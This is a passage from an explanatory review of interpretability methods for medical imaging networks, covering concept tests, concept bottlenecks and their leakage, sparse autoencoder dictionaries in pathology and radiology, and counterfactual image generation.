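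The results for nuclear area were mixed. Pathologists give larger nuclei higher grades, so area should push the network towards "tumour". A follow-up paper, *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020), reported a Br of 0.10 for area, weakly in favour of "tumour", but a TCAV score of 0.34, which means that larger nuclei pushed about two thirds of the images towards "normal". Both can be true, because sensitivities of 5, −1 and −1 have a positive mean although most of them are negative. A pathologist who saw only one score could easily misjudge how nuclear area affects the network.

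The 2020 paper also includes a network for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal vessels in babies born early. After discussions with ophthalmologists, the researchers selected six of 143 existing measurements of how wide, curved and twisted the vessels are. When they averaged each activation map before the regression, R² was between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the measurement and the layer, so the network contained good information about the signs ophthalmologists look for. But its input was a black-and-white map of the vessels, so it had little else to represent. The paper reports no Br or TCAV scores for this network, so the results don't show whether the network used these measurements to make its diagnosis.

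*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, warns that a concept can be read from a model's activations even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. The developers therefore also check each concept's direction with a steering test, in which they intervene on the model. They find the directions separately for chest X-rays and for X-rays of bones and joints, because otherwise a direction for "fracture" might partly separate one kind of X-ray from the other.

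### Networks that have to use the named concepts

A hospital that hasn't yet trained its network has another option, which is to build the concepts in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks in two stages. The first stage, g, turns an image x into a short list of concept scores, and the second, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

answer = f(g(x))

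In their main medical example, networks grade knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-rays. Radiologists had scored each knee on ten features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones, and had given an overall grade, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck networks were at least as accurate as an ordinary one, with a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44.

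The advantage of a bottleneck is that a clinician can correct it. Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, and the first stage gives both a score of 2. The grade is 2. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is an artefact can change its score to 0, and the grade drops to 1.2. (The real second stage was a small neural network. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear formula like this one, corrections helped less, and they couldn't explain why.)

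Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections without a clinician, by copying in values from the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. In a clinic, the radiologist would have to notice which scores were wrong, and would sometimes make a score less accurate.

Bottlenecks may also make networks less likely to rely on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of scenery in training and a different kind in the test. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck networks misidentified 48% to 50%. The same wing colour occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting wing colour.

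These tests require someone to label the concepts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off of concept methods, since the labels take work but clinicians can check the resulting explanations directly.

### Scores that contain more than their names

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem known as leakage. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated it on the same knee X-rays by leaving only one concept in the bottleneck. A single concept should be a poor guide to the overall grade, and predictions from one concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. But when the researchers trained both stages together, the errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, so the network's score for a concept predicted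 the grade much better than the concept's true value did.

Because the bone-spur score is a continuous number, it can also carry information about how severe the arthritis is. Suppose two knees both have a true spur score of 2, but one has severe arthritis and the other has mild arthritis. The first stage can give the severe knee 2.2 and the mild one 1.8. Both scores are close enough to 2 to look accurate, but the second stage can predict severity from whether the score is above or below 2.

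Training the two stages together encourages this, because the first stage then adjusts to reduce a combined error:

total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

When λ is small, training rewards accurate grades more than accurate concept scores. Koh and colleagues trained one knee network with λ = 0.01 and found that replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse. A radiologist who corrected those scores would remove information that the network used for grading.

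Margeloiu and colleagues recommend training the stages separately, with the second stage learning from the true concept values. With one concept, the errors of such a network were close to those for the true concept. In Koh's study, separate training gave only a slightly higher error when nobody corrected the scores (0.435 instead of 0.418), and it gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected.

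Leakage is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it doesn't directly harm a network's accuracy, and that even accurate concepts can leak. One check is to predict the answer using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the network's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than their true values do, the scores contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this directly, as the information a predicted concept carries about the answer beyond what its true value carries.

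A network can get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs and found scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.108 for the worst design and 0.002 for the best. The best design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Another test is to train the network with concept labels that belong to other images. These labels are useless, so if the network still gets the answers right, its concept scores must contain other information, a problem called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this and a second test, and found strong leakage in an earlier design that doesn't need concept labels from people. Its own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

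Some researchers think leakage can be useful. If ten concepts don't describe everything that matters about a knee, a strict bottleneck discards the rest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that in such cases, relying on the bottleneck alone can make the answers substantially less accurate. But leakage is a problem for expert review, because a radiologist who approves of "bone spurs" has not approved of whatever else the score contains.

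### Taking concepts from medical texts

Labels from experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to get them from the medical literature. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) introduces MONET (Medical Concept Retriever), a model that researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford built for skin images. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, they trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from textbooks and PubMed, a database of medical papers. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its own text closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. MONET can then score how well a term such as "ulcer" fits an unlabelled photograph.

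*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, by MONET's developers, lists three uses for the scores: checking datasets, checking classifiers, and building classifiers that base their predictions on concepts. An auditor could, for example, see whether a classifier's mistakes are concentrated in photographs with a particular concept. In AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, the developers report that board-certified dermatologists verified the annotations and that MONET can be competitive with models trained on human concept labels.

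General-purpose models can also perform well with little labelled data. In *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models* (2023), they performed about as well as MONET on one skin dataset after training on 40 to 60 labelled images, few enough for a dermatologist to label in an afternoon.

A version of TCAV can also use automatic concept scores instead of hand-picked examples. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses one model to score images for a list of concepts. It then uses linear regression to find the direction for each concept in a second model, and measures how sensitive the second model is to it. If the first model misjudges a concept, the direction will be wrong too, and a reader won't be able to tell from its name.

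In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose the concepts. Their system, KnoBo, searches medical texts for passages about a diagnosis and asks GPT-4 to turn them into questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" It uses the results to search again until it has 150 concepts. For chest X-rays, another language model reads the reports that accompany 377,110 images and labels each concept as present or absent. These labels are used to train 150 small classifiers, and the final diagnosis is based on a weighted sum of their outputs. During training, a penalty discourages weights that a language model judges to contradict medical knowledge.

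The researchers tested KnoBo on datasets with a deliberate shortcut. In one, the positive X-rays came from one collection and the negative ones from another. When the test set reversed this, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, and KnoBo's fell from 91.6% to 52.3%. Across five such X-ray datasets, KnoBo averaged 58.8% after the reversal and the ordinary network averaged 17.0%. For skin images, KnoBo averaged 70.5% and the ordinary network 47.6%.

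This is a big improvement, but guessing would give 50%. In the tests where the shortcut was the patient's age, or whether the patient was standing or lying down, KnoBo scored below 50%, so the shortcut was still skewing its predictions. Its concept scores probably contained some information about age and position. KnoBo was also less accurate than the ordinary network on skin images without a deliberate shortcut, at 78.1% against 84.3%.

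Two medical students reviewed a sample of 300 concepts, 30 from each of ten bottlenecks that covered two types of image and five sources of concepts. They rated each concept from 1 to 4 on how relevant it was to diagnosis and whether it could be verified from an image. Average relevance was between 3.67 and 3.93 for every source. Verifiability was lower, between 2.70 and 3.33, because textbooks contain many useful facts that can't be seen on an X-ray.

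Concepts that GPT-4 wrote without consulting any documents were rated about as relevant as the others. The documents are still useful, because they let a doctor look up where a concept came from. But the students judged only the wording of the concepts. They could say that ground-glass opacity is relevant to a lung infection, but not whether the classifier with that name responds to ground-glass opacity. Hou and colleagues also warn that language models may suggest concepts that are invented, clinically inappropriate or poorly supported by the image.

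### The choice of example images

Using everyday photographs, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that explanations of the same network depend heavily on the images used to define the concepts. They computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from two different image collections. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for each concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A simpler method explained the network's "hockey arena" answers by grandstands, goals and an ice rink with one collection, and by playthings and roads with the other.

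Both vectors can work because many things occur with a box in any one collection, and a classifier can use any of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend defining concepts with images that resemble the network's training data. A hospital would therefore use examples from its own scanners and patients, with the concept spread evenly across them.

The choice of dataset may matter less for medical images, since chest X-rays look much alike. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) reports that concept vectors for chest X-rays were stable across datasets. However, the vectors came from a network that reconstructs X-rays, not one that diagnoses them. The method also worked better for large findings, such as an enlarged heart, than for small ones.

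### Concepts that are hard to learn or to find

If a network's "bathroom" answers depend on "toilet", it should be able to recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a standard network's features, and compared their scores with those of the network being explained on its own classes. The concepts were usually harder to learn, with a median score of 7.6% (100% is perfect), compared with 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" using five main concepts, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore have recognised bathrooms in some other way, and toilets may just have tended to appear in the same images.

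The researchers suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Some medical concepts would probably pass, since the bottleneck networks' concept scores for the knee X-rays correlated at 0.87 or more with the radiologists' scores. Others, like a tiny calcification, might fail because they are small or rare. An auditor can't drop a sign from the list just because it is hard for networks to learn, but that difficulty is worth reporting.

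TCAV and regression concept vectors also assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but not every concept does. Suppose a network represents vessel width along one direction, and doctors consider both very narrow and very wide vessels abnormal. No single cutoff separates abnormal widths from normal ones, so a linear test for "abnormal width" could fail even though the network represents width perfectly. The analyst could test "too narrow" and "too wide" separately. A more flexible classifier could find the combined concept, but it might learn the concept from the activations even if the network had not already learned it.

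A failed linear test is hard to interpret. When Koh and colleagues looked for the ten knee concepts in an ordinary network, linear methods recovered them with an error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck networks. The ordinary network may have represented the concepts less well, or in a form that a linear method can't recover.

The number of concepts people can reliably check is also limited. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then predict the network's answer. With 8 concepts to check, people recognised 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. They predicted the answer correctly about 64% of the time in both cases, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and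 6% chose 64.

The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. That number reflects the options participants were given and their preferences as people untrained in the task, looking at everyday scenes. A dermatologist who has used the seven-point checklist for years might cope well with more. But KnoBo's 150 concepts are nearly five times the limit, and nobody in Yang's study had to use all of them to understand a diagnosis.

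### Skin cancer classifiers with known answers

The best way to check a concept test is to apply it to a network whose concepts are known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four signs from the seven-point checklist. They paired training images that differed a lot in the chosen sign and very little in the other six. TCAV passed if it ranked the right sign first, with statistical significance, in at least six of eight settings.

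It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers but failed for all four vision transformers, which are a newer type of network than convolutional networks. A rival method, which generated skin images with more or less of a sign and measured how the classifier's output changed, passed for all 16.

TCAV did worse in other tests. When the researchers retrained a classifier of the same design from a different random start, the correlation between the two sets of TCAV scores averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the rival method. They also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which left no real pattern to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% as large as the typical one for genuine melanoma classifiers. TCAV scores don't reflect the size of the sensitivities, so they can't easily distinguish strong reliance on a concept from trivial reliance.

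TCAV passed one test that it arguably should have failed. The researchers tried to train a classifier for blue-whitish veil by comparing images with high and low veil scores. Because veils are rare, the two groups hardly differed in veil but differed a lot in their blood vessels. TCAV still ranked veil as the most important concept, because the researchers had chosen its example images using the same scores, and those images had the same difference in blood vessels.

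In all these tests, another network, not a dermatologist, had labeled which images showed which sign. TCAV might do better with examples chosen by experts. But a hospital that uses it should at least repeat the analysis on a retrained copy of its network and on a copy trained with shuffled labels. It should distrust any concept that scores about the same on the shuffled-label copy as on the original.

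### Concepts that nobody thought of

TCAV tests only the concepts that people choose. With examples of laterality markers, it might well have exposed the shortcut in the COVID-19 networks, but someone would have had to suspect the markers first. Graziani and colleagues suggest testing for watermarks and text on medical images before a network goes into use, which is sensible but covers only the shortcuts that people already know about. A clinical vocabulary such as BI-RADS won't supply the rest, because its terms describe the breast rather than the scanner. A network could have excellent TCAV scores for every BI-RADS term and still get much of its accuracy from something else.

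A strict bottleneck doesn't fully solve this, because unnamed information can leak through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel that carries information the concepts miss directly from the image to the answer. Yang and colleagues tested a design of this kind on their X-rays with reversed shortcuts. It scored 30.6%, far below KnoBo's 58.8%, because the side channel let the shortcuts back in. A plain linear classifier on the image features scored almost the same, at 30.7%. To learn what such a channel carries, researchers have to extract features that have no names yet and then show them to experts.

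## Finding features nobody has named

To find features without a list of concepts, researchers sort the network's activations into candidate features, then look for names for them.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds unnamed features by grouping pieces of images. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into pieces at three scales, roughly for textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every piece to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and groups the pieces with similar activations. After discarding pieces that fit poorly into their group, it computes a TCAV score for each group, using the group's pieces as the example images.

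Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six image pieces. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the groups. On average, 56% described a group with the most common word or a synonym. In a standard photo classifier, the most important group for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

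ACE would probably struggle with medical images. It enlarges every piece of an image, which makes a speck of calcium look as big as a calcified mass, and it discards pieces that don't fit with the others, which removes anything rare. Some shortcuts also aren't confined to one part of the image, like the differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the sources of the COVIDx X-rays.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

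A sparse autoencoder is a small network that works on embeddings, so it can also pick up properties of a whole image. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Any one image contains only a few of these features, so it should be possible to find a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuild any embedding from just a few of them.

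The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an embedding e into a list of feature activations f:

f = max(0, We + b)

W has one row of learned weights per feature, b is a list of constants, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the embedding:

ê = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and c is another list of constants.

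Suppose a pathology network's embeddings have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) with direction (1, 0), tissue folds with direction (0.6, 0.8), and fat with direction (0, −1). The encoder's rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1), and all constants are zero. A patch of tissue has the embedding (2.6, 0.8). The encoder computes:

lymphocytes: 2.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 2

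folds: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1

fat: −0.8, which becomes 0

Two features are active, and the decoder adds their directions to recover the original embedding: 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). A pathologist who studied only the first number of the embedding would have found a mixed unit, because lymphocytes contribute 2 of its 2.6 and the fold contributes 0.6.

The computer learns the weights from many embeddings, without any labels. It adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error |e − ê|², the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. Training must also force most activations to zero, because a dictionary with many features could otherwise rebuild every embedding perfectly by copying its numbers.

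One way is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total activation:

loss = |e − ê|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. *SCALE* (2026) uses this version to turn the 1,536 numbers of a pathology embedding into 12,288 candidate concepts. The penalty also makes activations too low. With λ = 0.1, the penalty on the correct activations in the example is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Lowering the lymphocyte activation from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the activation below its correct value.

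The other common way to limit the number of active features is top-k, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but every image gets the same number of features. With k = 1, the fold in the example would be set to zero and the decoder would return (2, 0). A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of images, so a complicated image can have more active features than a plain one.

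### From a number to a name

A trained autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features. To find out what one detects, experts usually look at the images that activate it most, as they do with units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) show why it's worth checking which images in a large collection activate a feature most, even when its meaning seems obvious. In CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, they found a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They looked for a similar feature in DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and found one that also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most in a large general collection were of lamps.

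A feature's direction also lets experts test whether the network uses that feature. Stevens and colleagues change one activation, decode the result, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the network. In the example, setting the fold's activation to zero changes the embedding from (2.6, 0.8) to (2, 0). If the final layer's weights are 1 and 2, the score falls from 4.2 to 2, so more than half of the score depended on the fold. When Stevens and colleagues altered features for bird markings in this way, the predicted species changed.

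### Pathologists and the dictionary

Much of the medical work uses foundation models, large networks trained on broad image data and reused for many tasks. Le and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to a pathology foundation model in 2024 and validated several of its concepts qualitatively, according to Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*.

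Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger effort, PICASSO, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. They trained a top-k autoencoder on more than 120 million patches from slides of 32 cancer types. The autoencoder expands the 1,280 numbers of each embedding into 40,960 features and keeps 30 of them active, which explain over 80% of the variation in the embeddings. About 10,000 of the features are each active in more than one patch in a thousand.

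Two board-certified pathologists named the features. They first looked at the patches that activated a feature most and described what the patches had in common, such as dense lymphocytes or spindle-shaped cells. This was often not enough, because a single patch of tissue shows many things at once. For subtler features, they viewed a series of synthetic patches in which the feature got steadily stronger.

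The researchers also used gene activity to check features without relying on visual judgment. For a network that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, the most influential feature showed sheets of large cancer cells. When the researchers compared it with gene activity at 18,582 spots in tissue from four patients, it correlated best (r = 0.49) with a gene that is active in epithelial cells, the type of cell that breast cancer arises from. The second most influential feature showed lymphocytes together with cancer cells, and it correlated with a marker of B cells, which are lymphocytes. This might be the kind of mixed feature that autoencoders are supposed to separate, or a single pattern of cancer cells surrounded by lymphocytes.

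Switching off the five most influential features changed the network's answer from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of 1,000 patches. The network therefore depended on features that pathologists could recognise as signs of cancer.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that predicts from a slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, something pathologists can't normally tell by looking. Two of its top features showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centre of a gland. Pathologists know this pattern but hadn't linked it to EGFR. Across 530 patients, the two features correlated with the mutation at r = 0.19 and r = 0.33, so they account for only about 4% and 11% of the variation. The researchers say the link needs validation in other groups of patients.

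The dictionary also contained five features for tissue folds, which come from preparing the slide. To see if these were useful, the researchers trained a classifier on data where folds appeared with normal tissue and tested it on data where they appeared with tumours. It found only 61% of the tumours, but 95% once the researchers turned off the fold features. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) similarly masks features tied to scanners and tissue preparation.

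In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested more formally whether pathologists can make sense of such features. They used images of bowel tissue and a dictionary of 49,152 features, of which 250 are active for each image patch, according to the release page for mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*. Two pathologists, working blind, judged whether the panel of patches for each feature showed a single pattern. They said yes for 82% of the panels.

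The software had sorted features by whether they were specific to one diagnosis. The pathologists confirmed all 50 features that it had labelled as having a single meaning. They also saw a single pattern in 32 of the 38 that it had labelled as mixed, mostly because the same tissue pattern occurs in several diagnoses. (Together, these make up 93% of the two groups, so the overall 82% presumably includes other panels that did worse.) Diagnoses are therefore a poor substitute for a pathologist's judgement of whether a feature is mixed.

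Experts can recognise a pattern more easily than they can tell whether it is typical of a disease. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on 41,906 images of single blood cells. A specialist with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 sampled features, and the researchers report that the review confirmed a variety of meaningful features. They then compared two subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and picked the 50 features statistically most characteristic of each. Experts judged 32 of the 50 features picked for one subtype to be specific to it, but only 10 of the 50 picked for the other.

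The other 58 features are hard to interpret. Some may reflect chance differences between patients or the way a laboratory stained its slides. Others may be real signs of a subtype that specialists haven't learned to look for. Specialists can't tell which are which by looking at the same images again.

### Labels written by language models

Two pathologists can't name 40,960 features, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure for text. Researchers show the model some examples that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and it proposes what the first group has in common. A model then marks which new examples fit that description, and the researchers compare its marks with the feature's real activations.

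Bouzid and colleagues applied this to MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, and GPT-4o wrote the labels. Because they doubted that GPT-4o could read X-rays reliably, they showed it only the text that accompanied the images. A language model then used each label to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 other examples. They scored the predictions with F1:

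F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the model predicts. If 100 examples activate a feature and the model predicts 120, of which 90 are right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82.

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which the researchers treat as the level of guessing. The high-scoring labels included the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), calcified or twisted aortas (0.89), and the use of the word "however" (0.93), which describes the report's wording rather than the lungs. The remaining features may still be meaningful, because a model that sees only text would give a bad label to a feature for a visual texture that radiologists never write about.

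In the same study, the researchers tested whether the features could control the reports. They strengthened one feature at a time across 7,906 examinations and had a language model judge the changes. The best feature changed what it was supposed to, and nothing else, in 11.3% of reports. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and some were alarming. In one case, strengthening a feature labelled as notifying someone of findings by telephone added a collapsed lung to the report.

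In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave the images to a language model too. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, and two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. The autoencoders' reconstructions were good, with an R² of up to 0.941 for BiomedParse and 0.841 for DINOv3.

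With ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its performance at recognising anatomy, an AUC of about 0.80 compared with 0.907 for the full embedding. That percentage overstates the result, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would already count as 55%. Measured from the level of guessing, the ten features kept about 73% of the performance, which is still a lot for so few features.

MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote a description of each network's 100 cleanest features. For each feature, it used five images and data such as the type of scan and the patient's age and sex. A second copy of MedGemma then saw the same five images and tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so some were probably easy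 to rule out even if the right description was imprecise, such as a description of a brain when the images showed a knee.

No clinician checked these labels, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. Their dataset also excludes scans with disease, so the study shows that autoencoders can find features for organs and scan types, but not whether they can find features for tumours. The score that picked the cleanest features has the same weakness as the software in *Histoscope*. It is higher for features whose top images show the same few organs, so a clean feature for calcification, which can occur in many organs, might not be picked.

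### Would another dictionary have the same features?

The features an expert finds in a dictionary depend partly on the choices of the people who trained it, not only on which features the network uses. Dasdelen and colleagues counted the features that were strongly active on average. Their chosen settings gave about 2,900, but changing the dictionary's size gave between 1,700 and 3,500, and making the L1 penalty ten times stronger left 128.

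A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. For example, a feature for spiculated masses might become one for spiculated masses in fatty breasts and another for those in dense breasts. Bouzid and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their dictionary, where two features had the same label, "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm". They found seven apparent repetitions among the 61 best-labelled features.

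Splitting one sign across two features can mislead an audit. If someone switches off only one of them, the other may keep the diagnosis unchanged, and the sign will look unimportant.

Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this. When Dasdelen and colleagues trained their autoencoder three times, the number of strongly active features varied by only about 4%, but the features themselves could still have differed between runs. A hospital could train several autoencoders and show its experts only the features that recur.

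Korznikov and colleagues tested how well autoencoders find features using data whose true features were known. They built artificial embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, a top-k design, recovered 43%.

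This is worrying for medicine, where an important sign may be rare. It also gives some reason to prefer top-k, which PICASSO and *Histoscope* use, to the BatchTopK variants in both radiology studies. But the artificial features pointed in random directions, and features in a real network may be easier or harder to find.

The researchers then used real language models to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had learned much less because part of their dictionary was fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well a language model could explain their features, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They were just as good at changing a particular fact in the model, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

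Trained features could still be meaningful, since even a version with random directions can learn when to activate each one. But good interpretability and reconstruction scores are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Wesp and colleagues included an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights, and their autoencoders still reconstructed its embeddings with an R² of up to 0.915. The copy did much worse at recognising anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65. They left it out of the labelling test, so it isn't clear how many of its features MedGemma would have matched to a description.

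### Thousands of chances to be wrong

A large dictionary also produces chance correlations. If none of PICASSO's 40,960 features were related to a disease, about 2,000 would still correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this with knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features. The fakes correlate with one another and with the other features just as the originals do, but they add no information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets and gives each feature a weight. The score for a feature is:

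W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the fake|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

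Enkhbayar applied this to a small language model and the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed. At most 11 features can have had equally extreme negative scores, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. If two features carry the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one of them, and the other will fail the test. The 10% guarantee also assumes that the fakes imitate the originals well. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, but sparse features are zero most of the time.

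A feature can also pass the knockoff test without being valid evidence, because the test guards against chance associations but doesn't rule out shortcuts. On the COVID-19 X-rays, a feature for laterality markers would have passed easily, since the markers did predict the label.

The EGFR result shows why the number of candidate features matters. The weaker hobnailing feature had a p-value of 0.000013. Among 40,960 unrelated features, about 0.5 would be expected to have a p-value that low by chance. The stronger feature's p-value was too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. Kim and colleagues started with the features that most influenced the network, rather than just searching for the best correlations. But a network trained to predict the mutation will favour features that correlate with the mutation in the training data, which is another reason to test the link on new patients.

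### Unknown features and known ones

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Much of the evidence against the method comes from tasks where the concept was known from the start. In one evaluation with 113 text classification tasks, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In another, asking a language model to mention something worked better than strengthening the corresponding feature. After such results, a Google DeepMind team gave the method lower priority.

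This is to be expected in classification, because an autoencoder computes its features from the embedding. The features can't contain information the embedding lacks, and they usually lose some of it. A hospital that already suspects laterality markers would do better to collect examples and train a classifier to detect them, or to swap the markers and see whether the model's score changes.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question. It may still be familiar once someone sees it, like the laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. A dictionary could have listed those markers, along with hundreds of other features, for a radiologist to notice.

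The distinction isn't absolute, since Peng and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders are getting better at handling known concepts, and switching off tissue folds in PICASSO worked well. Peng and colleagues take their main examples of successful discovery from text, where a reader can check a proposed concept in seconds. Checking a feature of a tissue slide or a scan takes a specialist, and if the dictionary misses rare features, the specialist will never see some of the things an audit most needs to find. Researchers can fit the same kind of dictionary to any embedding, including a face template, but they can't treat a feature's absence from the dictionary as evidence that the network doesn't use it.

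## Generating altered medical images that change the diagnosis

Comparing two versions of the same image is easier than working out what many different images have in common, which an expert has to do to name a feature from a dictionary. A counterfactual image is a generated version of a patient's image, altered until the classifier's output changes. If a classifier labels a mole benign but labels a copy with darker pigment a melanoma, the pigment probably affects the classification, which a saliency map wouldn't reveal.

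A second network, the generator, produces the altered copy. A difference that an expert sees between the copy and the original may reflect the evidence the classifier uses, or it may be only an artifact of the generator.

### Moving an image towards another answer

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi (Morphing histoPathology Diffusion), a generator for tissue-slide images. Its main test case was a classifier that detects high microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. Microsatellites are short, repetitive stretches of DNA, and errors build up in them when a tumour can't repair its DNA properly. Doctors normally check for this instability with a laboratory test, but tumours that have it also tend to look different under the microscope, with more mucus, more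 immune cells and fewer well-formed glands.

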